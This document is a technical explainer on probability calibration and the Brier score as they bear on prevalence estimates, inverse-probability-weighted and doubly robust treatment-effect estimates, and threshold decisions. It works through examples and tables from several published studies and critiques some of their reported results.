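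Adding up the corrected probabilities gives the wrong total if the event becomes more common. In an epidemic, 400 of the 1,000 patients might return, with scores distributed as before both among patients who return and among those who don't. The corrected probabilities would add up to only 256. One remedy that Moreo describes uses the average corrected probability in each class of past cases, here 0.424 for patients who returned and 0.144 for the others. This month's average of 0.256 lies 40% of the way from 0.144 to 0.424, so the estimate is 40% of the 1,000 patients, or 400, which is correct.

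Errors in probabilities distort a count most when they all go in the same direction. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) added the same amount to the log-odds of every prediction, and several methods of estimating a share got worse as that amount grew.

### Inverse probability weighting

Other estimates divide by probabilities, commonly when estimating the effect of a treatment that was not assigned at random. Suppose nurses visit some discharged patients at home, and mostly choose frail ones.

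| Patients | Number | Visited | Readmitted after a visit | Readmitted without a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 100 | 80 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Robust | 100 | 20 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

A visit lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups. But 34% of all visited patients returned, compared with 26% of unvisited patients, so visits look harmful in a direct comparison.

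The propensity score is the probability that a person receives the treatment, given that person's characteristics. Here it is 80% for frail patients and 20% for robust ones. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) counts each treated person 1/q times, where q is the stated propensity score, and each untreated person 1/(1 − q) times. The 2 robust patients who returned after a visit count five times each, and the 32 frail ones count 1.25 times each, for a total of 50. So if nurses had visited all 200 patients, an estimated 25% would have returned. The same calculation for unvisited patients gives 35%, and the difference is the correct 10 points. In symbols, the estimated average effect is

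(1/n) Σ [TY/q − (1 − T)Y/(1 − q)],

where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the others, and Y is now the outcome that the treatment might affect. The Brier score of a propensity score compares q with T. The method assumes that the records include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and that everyone had some chance of treatment and some chance of none.

Nurses visited half the patients, so the base-rate forecaster gives everyone a propensity score of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. But every patient then gets a weight of 2, which reproduces the misleading direct comparison. *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023) uses the same case to show that calibration isn't sufficient for IPW. It also proves that calibration is necessary in the sense that, for any miscalibrated propensity score, IPW gives the wrong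 answer for some pattern of outcomes, even with unlimited data.

### Equal squared errors, unequal harm

Take a group with true propensity score p and stated score q, whose average outcome under treatment would be μ₁. A share p of the group receives the treatment and each of them counts 1/q times, so IPW estimates the average as μ₁ × p/q. The error is

μ₁ (p/q − 1).

The error in the estimate depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the stated probability q, whereas the Brier score depends on their difference. *Regularized calibrated estimation of propensity scores with model misspecification and high-dimensional data* (2017) calls p/q − 1 the relative error of the propensity score.

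| True score | Stated score | Added to expected Brier score | Correct weight | Weight used | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.0016 | 2 | 2.2 | 9% |
| 5% | 9% | 0.0016 | 20 | 11 | −44% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | 20 | 100 | 400% |

All three errors are 4 percentage points, so the Brier score penalizes them equally. If 40% of a group would return after a visit, the first error makes the estimate about 43% and the last makes it 200%. Van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (*Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, 2024) warn that a propensity score with a small squared calibration error can still give badly calibrated weights. They instead measure the average squared relative error, which is 0.008 for the first row and 16 for the last.

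A common variant, the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people. An error that multiplies every weight by the same factor then cancels, but errors that differ between groups remain.

A more accurate propensity score can even make the estimate worse. Suppose that nurses are also more likely to visit patients who live nearby, and that distance has no effect on readmission. Half of the frail patients and half of the robust ones live near the hospital. Nurses visit 95% of the frail patients who live nearby and 65% of those who live far away. For robust patients, the rates are 35% and 5%. A model that uses distance can predict these probabilities exactly, which lowers its expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.138. But the scores of 80% and 20% already gave an unbiased estimate, so using distance removes no bias. It makes the estimate less precise because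 it raises the largest weight on a visited patient from 5 to 20.

### The doubly robust estimator

Analysts often combine the propensity score with an outcome model, which predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment. The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented IPW, starts from these predictions and uses the weights only to correct them. If the model predicts m₁ under treatment, each person contributes

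m₁ + T(Y − m₁)/q

to the estimated average under treatment. For a group with true score p and true average μ₁, this comes to m₁ + (p/q)(μ₁ − m₁), and subtracting μ₁ leaves an error of

(μ₁ − m₁)(p/q − 1).

The bias of a doubly robust estimate is the outcome model's error multiplied by the relative error of the propensity score, so the estimate is unbiased if either model is right. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) is the special case in which the outcome model predicts 0 for everyone. If the outcome model is off by 10 percentage points, a propensity score of 46% when the true probability is 50% causes a bias of 0.9 points, and a score of 1% when the true probability is 5% causes a bias of 40 points. If the outcome model is exactly right, the bias is already zero and correcting the propensity score can't reduce it.

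The product also explains why some analysts choose a propensity score by its Brier score. If every stated score is at least ε, the bias in the estimated average under treatment is at most

(1/ε) × √E(μ₁ − m₁)² × √E(q − p)².

The last factor is the distance that the expected Brier score measures. With errors of 0.1 in the outcome model and 0.05 in the propensity score, the limit on the bias is 0.05 if no propensity score is below 10%, but 0.5 if propensity scores can be as low as 1%. A low Brier score is therefore much weaker evidence that the bias is small when some people have a very small chance of treatment.

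Ballinari and Bearth (2025), in *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, recommend choosing the calibrator with the lowest Brier score for this reason. Their theory requires the product of the two mean errors to shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of people n grows, so that the bias becomes small compared with the random error in the estimate. Neither model has to be that accurate alone, since errors that shrink like n^(−1/3) in both would be enough. The theory also requires every propensity score, before and after calibration, to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Platt scaling on raw probabilities doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because it can't leave a correct score unchanged.

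### A score designed for IPW

Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, replace the usual scores with one that penalizes errors according to the harm they do to an IPW estimate. Their method relies on a property of every smooth, strictly proper score. When a forecast q is close to the true probability p, its expected score exceeds the minimum by about

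½ w(p)(q − p)²,

where w is the weight function of the score. For the Brier score the excess is exactly (q − p)², so w is 2 everywhere. For the log loss, w(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows towards 0 and 1.

The weight function determines the score, apart from a constant. Let the cost of a forecast q change at the rate −w(q)(1 − q) if the event happens and w(q)q if it doesn't. The expected cost then changes at the rate

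−p w(q)(1 − q) + (1 − p) w(q)q = w(q)(q − p),

which is negative below p and positive above it, so the best forecast is p. An analyst can therefore choose any positive weight function and work back to a strictly proper score.

To find the right weights for IPW, Plaud and colleagues first derive an upper bound on the estimate's mean squared error. They assume that the outcomes are not too large and that the model that scores each person was trained on other people. They split the error into squared bias and variance and treat the two separately.

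For people under treatment, the bias is the average of μ₁(p/q − 1). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its square to the average of μ₁² times the average of (p/q − 1)². The variance rises because each treated person's weight is wrong by 1/q − 1/p. Since a share p of people receive treatment, this adds a term proportional to p(1/q − 1/p)². With the matching terms for untreated people, the limit is a constant plus a multiple of the average of

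D(p, q) = (p/q − 1)² + ((1 − p)/(1 − q) − 1)² + p(1/q − 1/p)² + (1 − p)(1/(1 − q) − 1/(1 − p))².

When q is close to p, the first term is about (q − p)²/p² and the third is about (q − p)²/p³. The other two are the same with 1 − p in place of p. For a score's excess to match this sum, its weight function must be

w(p) = 2/p² + 2/(1 − p)² + 2/p³ + 2/(1 − p)³.

| True probability | Brier score | Log loss | Tailored score |
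|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 48 |
| 20% | 2 | 6.3 | 307 |
| 5% | 2 | 21 | 16,800 |
| 1% | 2 | 101 | 2,020,000 |

The tailored score penalizes a small error 350 times as heavily at a probability of 5% as at 50%. The log loss penalizes it about five times as heavily, and the Brier score penalizes it equally at both. The tailored score's excess matches D exactly only for tiny errors, but it is still close for larger ones. When the stated probability is 1% and the true probability is 5%, D is 336 and the excess is 325.

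The tailored score also needs a new way of turning a model's raw output into a probability. With the usual sigmoid, the training corrections become enormous near 0 and 1, and in one test they grew uncontrollably almost immediately. Plaud and colleagues derive a flatter curve that prevents this. For a raw output of 10, the sigmoid gives 99.995%, while their curve gives about 67%. The models they compare therefore differ in both the score and the curve, so some of the benefit may come from the curve, which makes extreme probabilities hard to reach.

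The limit also exaggerates the importance of errors near 0 and 1 in large studies. The variance part shrinks as the number of people grows and the bias part doesn't, but Plaud and colleagues multiply both by the larger of the two constants. If the constants differed only because of this shrinkage, an error at a probability of 5% in a study of 1,000 people should count about 51 times as much as one at 50%, rather than 350 times as much, as it does in the limit.

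### How well the tailored score worked

Plaud and colleagues trained propensity models with the tailored score and with the log loss. They didn't train any with the Brier score, so their results bear on it only indirectly. Three of their benchmarks used linear models:

- Kang and Schafer is a simulation designed to be difficult. The models see only distorted versions of the variables that matter, and many people have extreme propensity scores. The true effect is 10.
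- IHDP has records of 747 children from a study of home visits, with simulated test results.
- Jobs has records from a study of job training, with simulated employment outcomes.

The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimated effect. Trimming means dropping people with extreme propensity scores.

| Benchmark | Estimator | Log loss | Log loss with trimming | Tailored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
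| Kang and Schafer | IPW | 66.90 | 6.54 | 2.68 |
| Kang and Schafer | Hájek | 8.12 | 8.10 | 1.95 |
| Kang and Schafer | Doubly robust | 46.51 | 6.21 | 5.07 |
| IHDP | IPW | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| IHDP | Hájek | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| IHDP | Doubly robust | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Jobs | IPW | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Jobs | Hájek | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Jobs | Doubly robust | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The tailored score improved plain IPW estimates on all three benchmarks, and greatly on the difficult one. On IHDP it made the Hájek and doubly robust estimates worse, and on Jobs simple trimming did better with every estimator. On Kang and Schafer, its doubly robust estimate was still about 5 away from the true effect of 10, because the outcome model was also wrong.

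A version that matched only the bias terms had a lower IPW error than the full score on IHDP (0.27 against 0.34) but a higher one on Kang and Schafer (3.39 against 2.68). The heavier penalty near 0 and 1 seems to help mainly when extreme propensity scores are common.

A larger test used 32 simulated settings from a 2017 competition, with three estimators in each, which gave 96 comparisons for each model. For a neural network, Plaud and colleagues state that the tailored score did better in 95 comparisons, but their full results show that it did better in 83, worse in 9 and the same in 4. For boosted trees it did better in 62, worse in 15 and the same in 19, and 9 of the 15 worse results were with the doubly robust estimator. The gains were larger in settings where more people had propensity scores near 0 or 1.

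The tailored score would be a very unstable guide for choosing a calibrator. One treated person with a stated probability of treatment of 1% adds about 10,000 to the total, enough to raise the average over 1,000 people by 10. An untreated person's contribution falls without limit as the stated probability approaches 0, so isotonic regression could get an infinitely good result by giving 0 to a few people who happened not to receive the treatment. The Brier score is less relevant to IPW but much steadier.

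### When a lower Brier score should help

A lower Brier score should improve an estimated treatment effect if three conditions hold. The first is that the propensity scores stay well away from 0 and 1. Between 20% and 80%, the tailored weight varies by a factor of about six, so the Brier score's equal weights are a tolerable approximation, but they are not at 5%. Deshpande and Kuleshov prove that perfect calibration keeps propensity scores within the range of the true ones, so if every true score is between 10% and 90%, every calibrated one is too. Real calibrators can produce more extreme scores. A 0 from isotonic regression makes the weight infinite, and merged Venn-Abers probabilities can still be very small when the calibration set is large.

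The second condition is that the original scores have a large calibration error to remove. Among people with the same calibrated score q, the average of p/q is 1. Any bias that remains in IPW arises because, within that group, the people more likely to receive treatment would also have had different outcomes, and no calibrator can remove it. Switching calibrators can therefore do little for the estimate if the original scores are already nearly calibrated.

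The third condition, which applies to the doubly robust estimator, is that the outcome model leaves some bias to correct. In simulations by Ballinari and Bearth, all the estimators did well when a linear model could predict the outcomes, even though the propensity score was hard to estimate.

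## Experiments with calibrated propensity scores

Ballinari and Bearth tested whether propensity scores with a lower Brier score give better estimates of a treatment effect. They simulated studies with a known effect, corrected the propensity scores with six calibrators, and compared the resulting doubly robust estimates. They advise analysts to use the calibrator with the lowest Brier score.

### Six simulated settings

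Each simulated person has 30 characteristics, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first two affect both treatment and outcome. Treatment raises a person's outcome by the average of these two, so the true average effect is 0.5. Outcomes also include random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Ballinari and Bearth used three kinds of propensity score. The easy ones follow a logistic curve and lie between 27% and 73%. The difficult ones depend on the smaller of the two characteristics, along a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, and run from 10% to 70%. The extreme ones follow the same curve but run from 5% to 95%. Each kind was combined with an outcome that is easy to predict and one that is difficult to predict, which gives six settings.

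The experiments used three learners: a random forest, gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and Lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Each learner supplied both the propensity scores and the outcome predictions. Every experiment was repeated on 1,000 samples of 2,000 people, and again with samples of 4,000 and 8,000.

Ballinari and Bearth used cross-fitting, as cross-validation is called in this setting, to score each person with models trained on other people. They then divided each held-out part again, fitted the calibrator on some of the pieces and applied it to the remaining one. If 2,000 people were split into five parts and each part was halved, each calibrator would be fitted on only 200 people.

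The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimated effect for samples of 2,000 with the difficult outcome. Platt scaling used raw probabilities.

| Propensity scores | Learner | No correction | Platt | Beta | Venn-Abers | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Random forest | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 1.237 |
| Easy | Boosting | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 1.293 |
| Easy | Lasso | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 1.309 |
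| Difficult | Random forest | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 1.530 |
| Difficult | Boosting | 0.086 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.983 |
| Difficult | Lasso | 0.141 | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 1.516 |
| Extreme | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 1.859 |
| Extreme | Boosting | 0.199 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.386 |
| Extreme | Lasso | 0.159 | 0.285 | 0.163 | 0.075 | 1.515 |

With easy propensity scores, every calibrator except isotonic regression left the error almost unchanged. With extreme scores, calibration could greatly reduce the error. The uncorrected boosting estimates averaged 0.69 instead of 0.5, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 7.5% of samples. After Venn-Abers calibration, the estimates averaged 0.52 and the intervals contained the true effect in 93% of samples. An easy outcome only partly offset the effect of extreme scores, with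 a boosting error of 0.145 before correction, 0.077 after Platt scaling and 0.074 after Venn-Abers.

The boosting error probably arose because the boosted model had learned too little about who gets treated. Very large weights were not the main cause, since truncating and rescaling them lowered the error only from 0.199 to 0.198. For samples of 4,000, Ballinari and Bearth's tuning doubled the model's learning rate and kept the same number of trees. The uncorrected error fell to 0.047, and Platt scaling lowered it only to 0.045. Doubling a sample reduces random error by only 29%, so much of the improvement probably came from the higher learning rate. Better tuning might therefore have achieved much of what calibration did for samples of 2,000.

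With extreme scores, Platt scaling raised the error of the Lasso estimates from 0.159 to 0.285 and tripled their standard deviation, which suggests that a few people received very large weights. The true scores level off at 5% and 95%, but a sigmoid continues towards 0 and 1. Venn-Abers calibration can level off too, and it cut the error to 0.075. With Lasso, four of the five calibrators other than isotonic regression increased the error, although Ballinari and Bearth write that all five at least halved the error in this setting.

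This failure did not recur with 4,000 people, where Platt scaling reduced the Lasso error from 0.199 to 0.050. However, when the scores were difficult but less extreme, Venn-Abers still did much better than Platt scaling for Lasso. Its error was 0.042 with 4,000 people and 0.032 with 8,000, compared with 0.089 and 0.085 for Platt scaling.

Isotonic regression had an error above 1, which is twice the true effect, in 14 of the 18 combinations of setting and learner. Ballinari and Bearth explain that it pushes some scores to 0 or 1, which causes a large bias. But in the easiest setting the bias was at most 0.22, while the standard deviation was about 1.2 or 1.3, so extreme estimates in some samples seem to have been the larger problem there.

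### What calibration changes in large samples

Ballinari and Bearth also prove that, under certain conditions, calibration makes no difference to the doubly robust estimate in very large samples. With or without it, the estimate's error is approximately normal with mean zero and variance V/n, where

V = Var(μ₁ − μ₀) + E(σ₁²/p) + E(σ₀²/(1 − p)).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are a person's expected outcomes with and without treatment, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the actual outcomes around them, and p is the true propensity score. The formula doesn't include the stated score.

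The formula also provides a benchmark for the simulations. For 2,000 people, it gives an error of about 0.046 with easy propensity scores and 0.067 with extreme ones. The uncorrected estimates in the easy settings had errors of about 0.05, so calibration could improve them only slightly. In the hardest setting, Venn-Abers calibration reduced the error of the boosting estimates to the benchmark.

For the theorem to apply, the calibrated scores must approach the true ones as the sample grows. Their error has two parts. The first is the distance between the best calibrator's output and the true scores, which is never larger than the original model's error because leaving the scores unchanged is always an option. The second is the distance between the fitted calibrator and the best one. The product of this second distance and the outcome model's error must shrink faster than 1/√n.

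Platt scaling on raw probabilities fails this condition. Because it can't leave a correct score unchanged, some error in the propensity scores remains however large the study is. If the outcome model's error shrinks like n^(−1/3), the bias of the estimate can shrink no faster, while its random error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Going from 1,000 people to a million divides the bias by 10 and the random error by about 32, so the confidence intervals eventually become too narrow to allow for the bias.

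Beta calibration and Platt scaling on log-odds avoid this problem. The problem may also matter only in very large samples. With 8,000 people, a difficult outcome and difficult scores, Platt scaling on raw probabilities had errors of 0.031 for forests and 0.029 for boosting, compared with 0.030 and 0.029 for Venn-Abers.

### Testing the Brier rule

To support their advice, Ballinari and Bearth plotted the error of each estimate against the Brier score of its propensity scores, using samples of 4,000 people from the setting where the outcome and the propensity scores were both hard to estimate. Lower Brier scores went with smaller bias. They found the same pattern when they replaced the Brier score with the squared distance from the true propensity scores, which an analyst can calculate only in a simulation. The link was weaker for Lasso, whose outcome predictions were poor. The errors of its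 estimates varied widely even when its Brier score fell a lot.

They then tried the rule itself with boosting, choosing the calibrator with the lowest Brier score in each sample. They report a root mean squared error of 0.0016, 60% lower than without correction. This cannot be right, because their table gives 0.065 without correction and between 0.040 and 0.045 for the five calibrators in the trial. The theorem's benchmark for this setting is 0.038.

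The reported figure is almost certainly a mean squared error rather than a root mean squared error. The square of 0.040 is 0.0016, which is 62% below the square of 0.065. The root mean squared error would then be 0.040, which is 38% below 0.065. The paper's first version, *Propensity Score Calibration for Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2024), contains the same figure.

An error of 0.040 would match Platt scaling and beta calibration, and Venn-Abers had 0.041. The rule therefore worked, but always using any one of these three methods would have worked about as well. The trial mainly shows that the Brier score can identify when correction helps, and it provides little evidence about how to choose among good calibrators.

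Ballinari and Bearth left isotonic regression out of the trial because it had performed badly, with an error of 0.406 in this setting, and they advise analysts to avoid it. Leaving it out means they never tested the rule on the calibrator most likely to make it fail. Suppose isotonic regression gives 20 of 4,000 people a score of 0 when their true propensity scores are all 10%. This adds only 20 × 0.01/4,000 = 0.00005 to the expected Brier score, too little to notice. On average, two of the 20 receive treatment. If the software replaces 0 with 0.001, each of the two gets a weight of 1,000. An error of 1 in the predicted outcome for either of them, which is typical given the noise, then moves the estimated effect by 1,000/4,000 = 0.25, half the true effect.

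Lasso with extreme scores and 2,000 people would also have been a harder test, because the choice between Platt scaling and Venn-Abers mattered a lot there. Ballinari and Bearth report the rule's error only for boosting in one setting.

### Language courses in Switzerland

Ballinari and Bearth also applied the calibrators to records of 80,706 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Of these, 2,412 took a language course. The outcome is how many of the following six months each person worked. The researchers expected a negative effect, since people on a course have less time to look for a job.

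Nobody knows the true effect, so they took random subsamples and compared the results with those from the full data. With a random forest, they got these estimates, in months of work:

| Sample | Fall in Brier score with Platt scaling | No correction | Platt scaling | Venn-Abers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.00039 | −0.730 | −0.614 | −0.628 |
| 25% | 0.00071 | −0.678 | −0.669 | −0.675 |
| 50% | 0.00074 | −0.650 | −0.628 | −0.637 |
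| All | 0.00071 | −0.594 | −0.587 | −0.587 |

In the smallest sample, Platt scaling had the lowest Brier score and moved the estimate most of the way to the full-sample figure. But how much the Brier score fell poorly predicted how much the estimate changed. In the 25% sample, the Brier score fell almost twice as much, but the estimate moved by only 0.009. In the 12.5% sample, Venn-Abers lowered the Brier score by 0.00008 but moved the estimate by 0.102, nearly as much as Platt scaling did.

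Only 3% of these people took a course, so predicting 3% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.0290. The forest scored 0.0287 on the full data before correction and 0.0280 after Platt scaling. Even differences in the fourth decimal place are therefore a noticeable share of the forest's improvement over predicting 3% for everyone.

The 12.5% sample in the table was also favorable. Ballinari and Bearth drew ten samples of that size, and for the forest, Platt scaling had the lowest Brier score in nine of them. The forest's average estimate across the ten samples moved only from −0.695 to −0.659, about a third of the way to −0.594. For boosting, beta calibration had the lowest Brier score in six of the ten samples, but it moved the average estimate only from −0.699 to −0.690. For Lasso, no calibrator moved the average by more than 0.005.

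The full-sample estimate is also an uncertain target, since without correction it was −0.594 with the forest, −0.560 with boosting and −0.471 with Lasso. Platt scaling moved the Lasso estimate to −0.552 but slightly worsened the Brier score. If the true effect is close to the forest's figure, following the Brier rule would have meant rejecting a correction that improved the Lasso estimate.

### Where calibration helped most

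Two other studies tested calibration with plain IPW. Neither compared calibrators by their Brier scores, but both help to show when calibration matters.

Gutman, Karavani and Shimoni (2022), in *Propensity score models are better when post-calibrated*, distorted true propensity scores by multiplying their log-odds by factors from 0.25 to 3, then applied Platt scaling. Larger distortions caused larger errors in the estimated effect, and Platt scaling removed more error in those cases. This test is favorable to a calibrator because the distortion keeps the scores in the same order and loses no information.

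A more realistic test used five data sets from a 2016 competition, each with 4,802 people and 58 characteristics taken from a real medical study. The competition's organizers simulated the treatments and outcomes. Platt scaling substantially improved the estimates from random forests and boosted trees, sometimes making them better than those from logistic regression. Logistic regression improved less because it already minimizes the log loss and so tends to be better calibrated. All five data sets came from a single simulated process, which the researchers chose partly because the treated and untreated groups overlapped well.

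Gutman and colleagues also checked covariate balance, which is how similar the treated and untreated groups are after weighting. Calibration did not consistently reduce the largest difference between the groups, so they concluded that better balance did not explain the better estimates. That conclusion is too strong for their first simulation, where the outcome is a weighted sum of four characteristics, plus the treatment effect and noise. Apart from noise, the estimate can be wrong only if those characteristics are unbalanced or the weights have the wrong total. The weighted sum can become better balanced even if the largest difference in any single characteristic stays the same.

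Deshpande and Kuleshov simulated studies of a drug's effect on recovery time, with four rules for who received the drug. They estimated the propensity scores by logistic regression and corrected them with a sigmoid or isotonic regression.

| Simulated study | Fall in ECE | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.348 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.014 | 0.211 | 0.195 |
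| C | 0.025 | 0.164 | 0.148 |
| D | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.048 |

The estimate improved most in study A, where the ECE fell least. Like the Brier score, the ECE gives no extra weight to errors in propensity scores near 0 and 1, which distort an IPW estimate most. In study B, an unweighted comparison had an error of 0.223, so weighting barely helped before or after calibration.

Deshpande and Kuleshov's most striking result comes from a genome-wide association study, which looks for mutations that affect a trait such as height. They treated each of 1,000 simulated mutations in turn as the treatment and used the others to predict who carries it. Naive Bayes is fast enough to make this many predictions, but its probabilities are often far too close to 0 or 1. Calibration reduced the error across all the estimated effects from 1,456 to 18.2 with naive Bayes, but only from 27.9 to 23.6 with logistic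 regression.

Calibrated naive Bayes also processed more than twice as many mutations per second as logistic regression. Its error was close to the 19.9 of a linear mixed model, a standard method in genetics, and with standard errors of 1.7 and 3.6, the difference could easily be due to chance. On five other simulated genetic datasets, calibrated IPW beat uncalibrated IPW every time but beat the mixed model only twice.

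### Calibrating the weights themselves

Van der Laan and colleagues found a way to use isotonic regression without infinite weights. They choose the weights directly. Let v be the weight for a treated person, which ideally equals 1/p. The expected squared error of the weights among treated people is

E[T(v − 1/p)²] = E(Tv²) − 2E(v) + a constant.

The middle term reduces to −2v on average because T/p averages 1 among people with any given propensity score. The analyst can therefore minimize the sum of Tv² − 2v over the sample without knowing p, provided that a higher score never gets a larger weight.

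The solution puts people into blocks, as isotonic regression does. For a block of N people, m of them treated, the sum is mv² − 2Nv, where v is the block's weight. The sum is lowest at v = N/m, the reciprocal of the share treated. The weights from the new objective are therefore exactly the reciprocals of the probabilities from ordinary isotonic regression.

Van der Laan and colleagues differ from Ballinari and Bearth in the data they use to fit the calibrator. They train the propensity models by cross-fitting, then fit a single isotonic regression to everyone's scores, including those of the people they will weight. A treated person's block therefore always contains at least one treated person, so the weight is finite. Ballinari and Bearth fitted the calibrator on other people, so a treated person could land in a block where nobody else had received treatment. The pooled fit also makes the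 weights of the treated people in each block add up to the number of people in that block. If 2 of 40 people in a block received treatment, each of them gets a weight of 20.

This approach is closely related to Venn-Abers calibration, which computes two probabilities for each person, one for each possible label. The Venn-Abers guarantee applies to the probability computed with the correct label. In a study of past treatments, the analyst knows who received treatment and can use that probability. If a single model trained on other people produces all the scores, the pooled fit gives each person exactly this probability.

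Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from a 2017 competition, with 250 data sets of 4,302 people in each setting. The table shows their doubly robust estimates in the four settings where some people had propensity scores near 0 or 1. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Setting | Error, no correction | Error, Platt | Error, isotonic weights | Coverage, Platt | Coverage, isotonic weights |
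|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.072 | 68% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 87% | 92% |
| 22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 32% | 79% |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 84% | 92% |

Both corrections reduced the root mean squared error in all four settings. Isotonic weights always gave less biased estimates than Platt scaling, but in settings 20 and 24 these estimates varied so much more that their total error was larger. The isotonic weights also gave more reliable confidence intervals in every setting. The better choice might therefore depend on whether an analyst mainly wants an accurate estimate or needs a trustworthy interval. In four further settings, which had few extreme propensity scores, Platt scaling, isotonic weights and no correction had the same errors to the precision reported.

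Comparing these two methods by Brier score on the people in the study would be unfair, because the pooled isotonic regression was fitted to their treatments. Testing both methods on new people would be fairer, but the pooled fit could then give a propensity score of 0 to someone who received treatment. Van der Laan and colleagues prevent this by raising any lower propensity score to the smallest one given to a treated person in the original sample.

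## Decisions made with recalibrated probabilities

Unlike an error in a propensity score, which changes the weights in an estimate, an error in a probability used for a decision often has no effect, because many different probabilities lead to the same action. More accurate probabilities therefore improve decisions only when they change the action chosen.

### When to act

Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to visit a discharged patient. Visiting someone who would have stayed well costs C₁, and failing to visit someone who then returns to hospital costs C₂. If the patient's probability of returning is p, the expected cost of a visit is (1 − p)C₁ and the expected cost of no visit is pC₂. The visit is the cheaper choice when pC₂ is larger than (1 − p)C₁, which rearranges to

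p > c, where c = C₁/(C₁ + C₂).

If missing a readmission is nine times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold c is 10%.

The probability threshold for taking an action depends on how much the action changes the loss in each outcome. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) gives the example of Alice, who loses 1 if she carries an umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if she leaves it at home and it rains, and 0 if she leaves it at home and it stays dry. Carrying it adds 2 to her loss on a dry day and saves her 3 in the rain, so she minimizes her expected loss by carrying it when the probability of rain is above 2/5. Forecasts of 41% and 99% are equally useful to her because she takes the umbrella either way.

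### Which corrections change decisions

Recalibration changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold c. The hospital's correction lowers 80% to 60%, 40% to 20% and 10% to 4%. The table shows the effect of this correction for nurses with different thresholds, with costs scaled so that a needless visit costs c and a missed readmission costs 1 − c.

| Threshold | Visits before correction | Visits after | Cost per 1,000 patients before | Cost after |
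|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 35 |
| 15% | 500 | 500 | 65 | 65 |
| 30% | 500 | 200 | 110 | 80 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| 70% | 200 | 0 | 80 | 60 |

The correction helps nurses whose thresholds lie between 4% and 10%, 20% and 40%, or 60% and 80%. It makes no difference to nurses with other thresholds, although it brings every patient's probability closer to the truth.

A strictly increasing correction doesn't help a nurse who always makes exactly k visits. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that with k fixed, the total cost is a constant minus the number of visited patients who would have returned, so only the ranking matters. Venn-Abers calibration can make the choice of patients worse if the last visit falls within a group of tied patients, so the nurse should break the tie with the original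 scores. Calibration matters if some of the k visits may not be worth making. With time for 400 visits and a threshold of 30%, the nurse would make all 400 using the uncorrected probabilities but only 200 using the corrected ones.

Recalibration also adds little if the nurse has already chosen a cutoff from past records. With a threshold of 30%, the nurse would find from those records that visiting only patients with scores above 50% costs less than visiting everyone above 30%. This cutoff leads to the same 200 visits as the corrected probabilities, but it works for only one ratio of costs. If visits to distant patients cost more, the nurse needs a different cutoff for them, whereas calibrated probabilities can be compared with any threshold.

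Once people choose cutoffs this way, the model with the better Brier score can be the wrong choice. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) compared a naive Bayes model with a decision tree in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*. Naive Bayes ranked cases better, with an AUC of 0.791 against 0.671, but had the worse Brier score, 0.328 against 0.231. They calculated each model's expected cost, averaged over all thresholds, under three rules for choosing the cutoff.

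| Cutoff | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the user's threshold | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Set by rank, acting on more cases when misses cost more | 0.188 | 0.248 |

With cutoffs set by rank, naive Bayes had the lowest loss of all six combinations. Correcting its probabilities would resolve the conflict. No cutoff rule can achieve a lower loss than perfectly recalibrated probabilities with the same ranking, so perfect recalibration would give naive Bayes a Brier score of 0.188 or less.

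Alves and Vermeersch found the same conflict when deciding which of a language model's answers to accept without human review. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether each answer was correct. Its Brier score was 0.16, about the same as always forecasting the base rate, while a rival method did better, at 0.13. But when they used data to set each method's cutoff so that the accepted answers would reach a high target accuracy, the classifier accepted the most answers, because it was best at telling right answers from wrong.

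### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score has a direct meaning for decisions. Imagine many users who act on the same forecast q, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the event doesn't happen, each user whose threshold is below q has acted needlessly, at a cost of c. Adding up these costs gives

∫₀^q c dc = q²/2.

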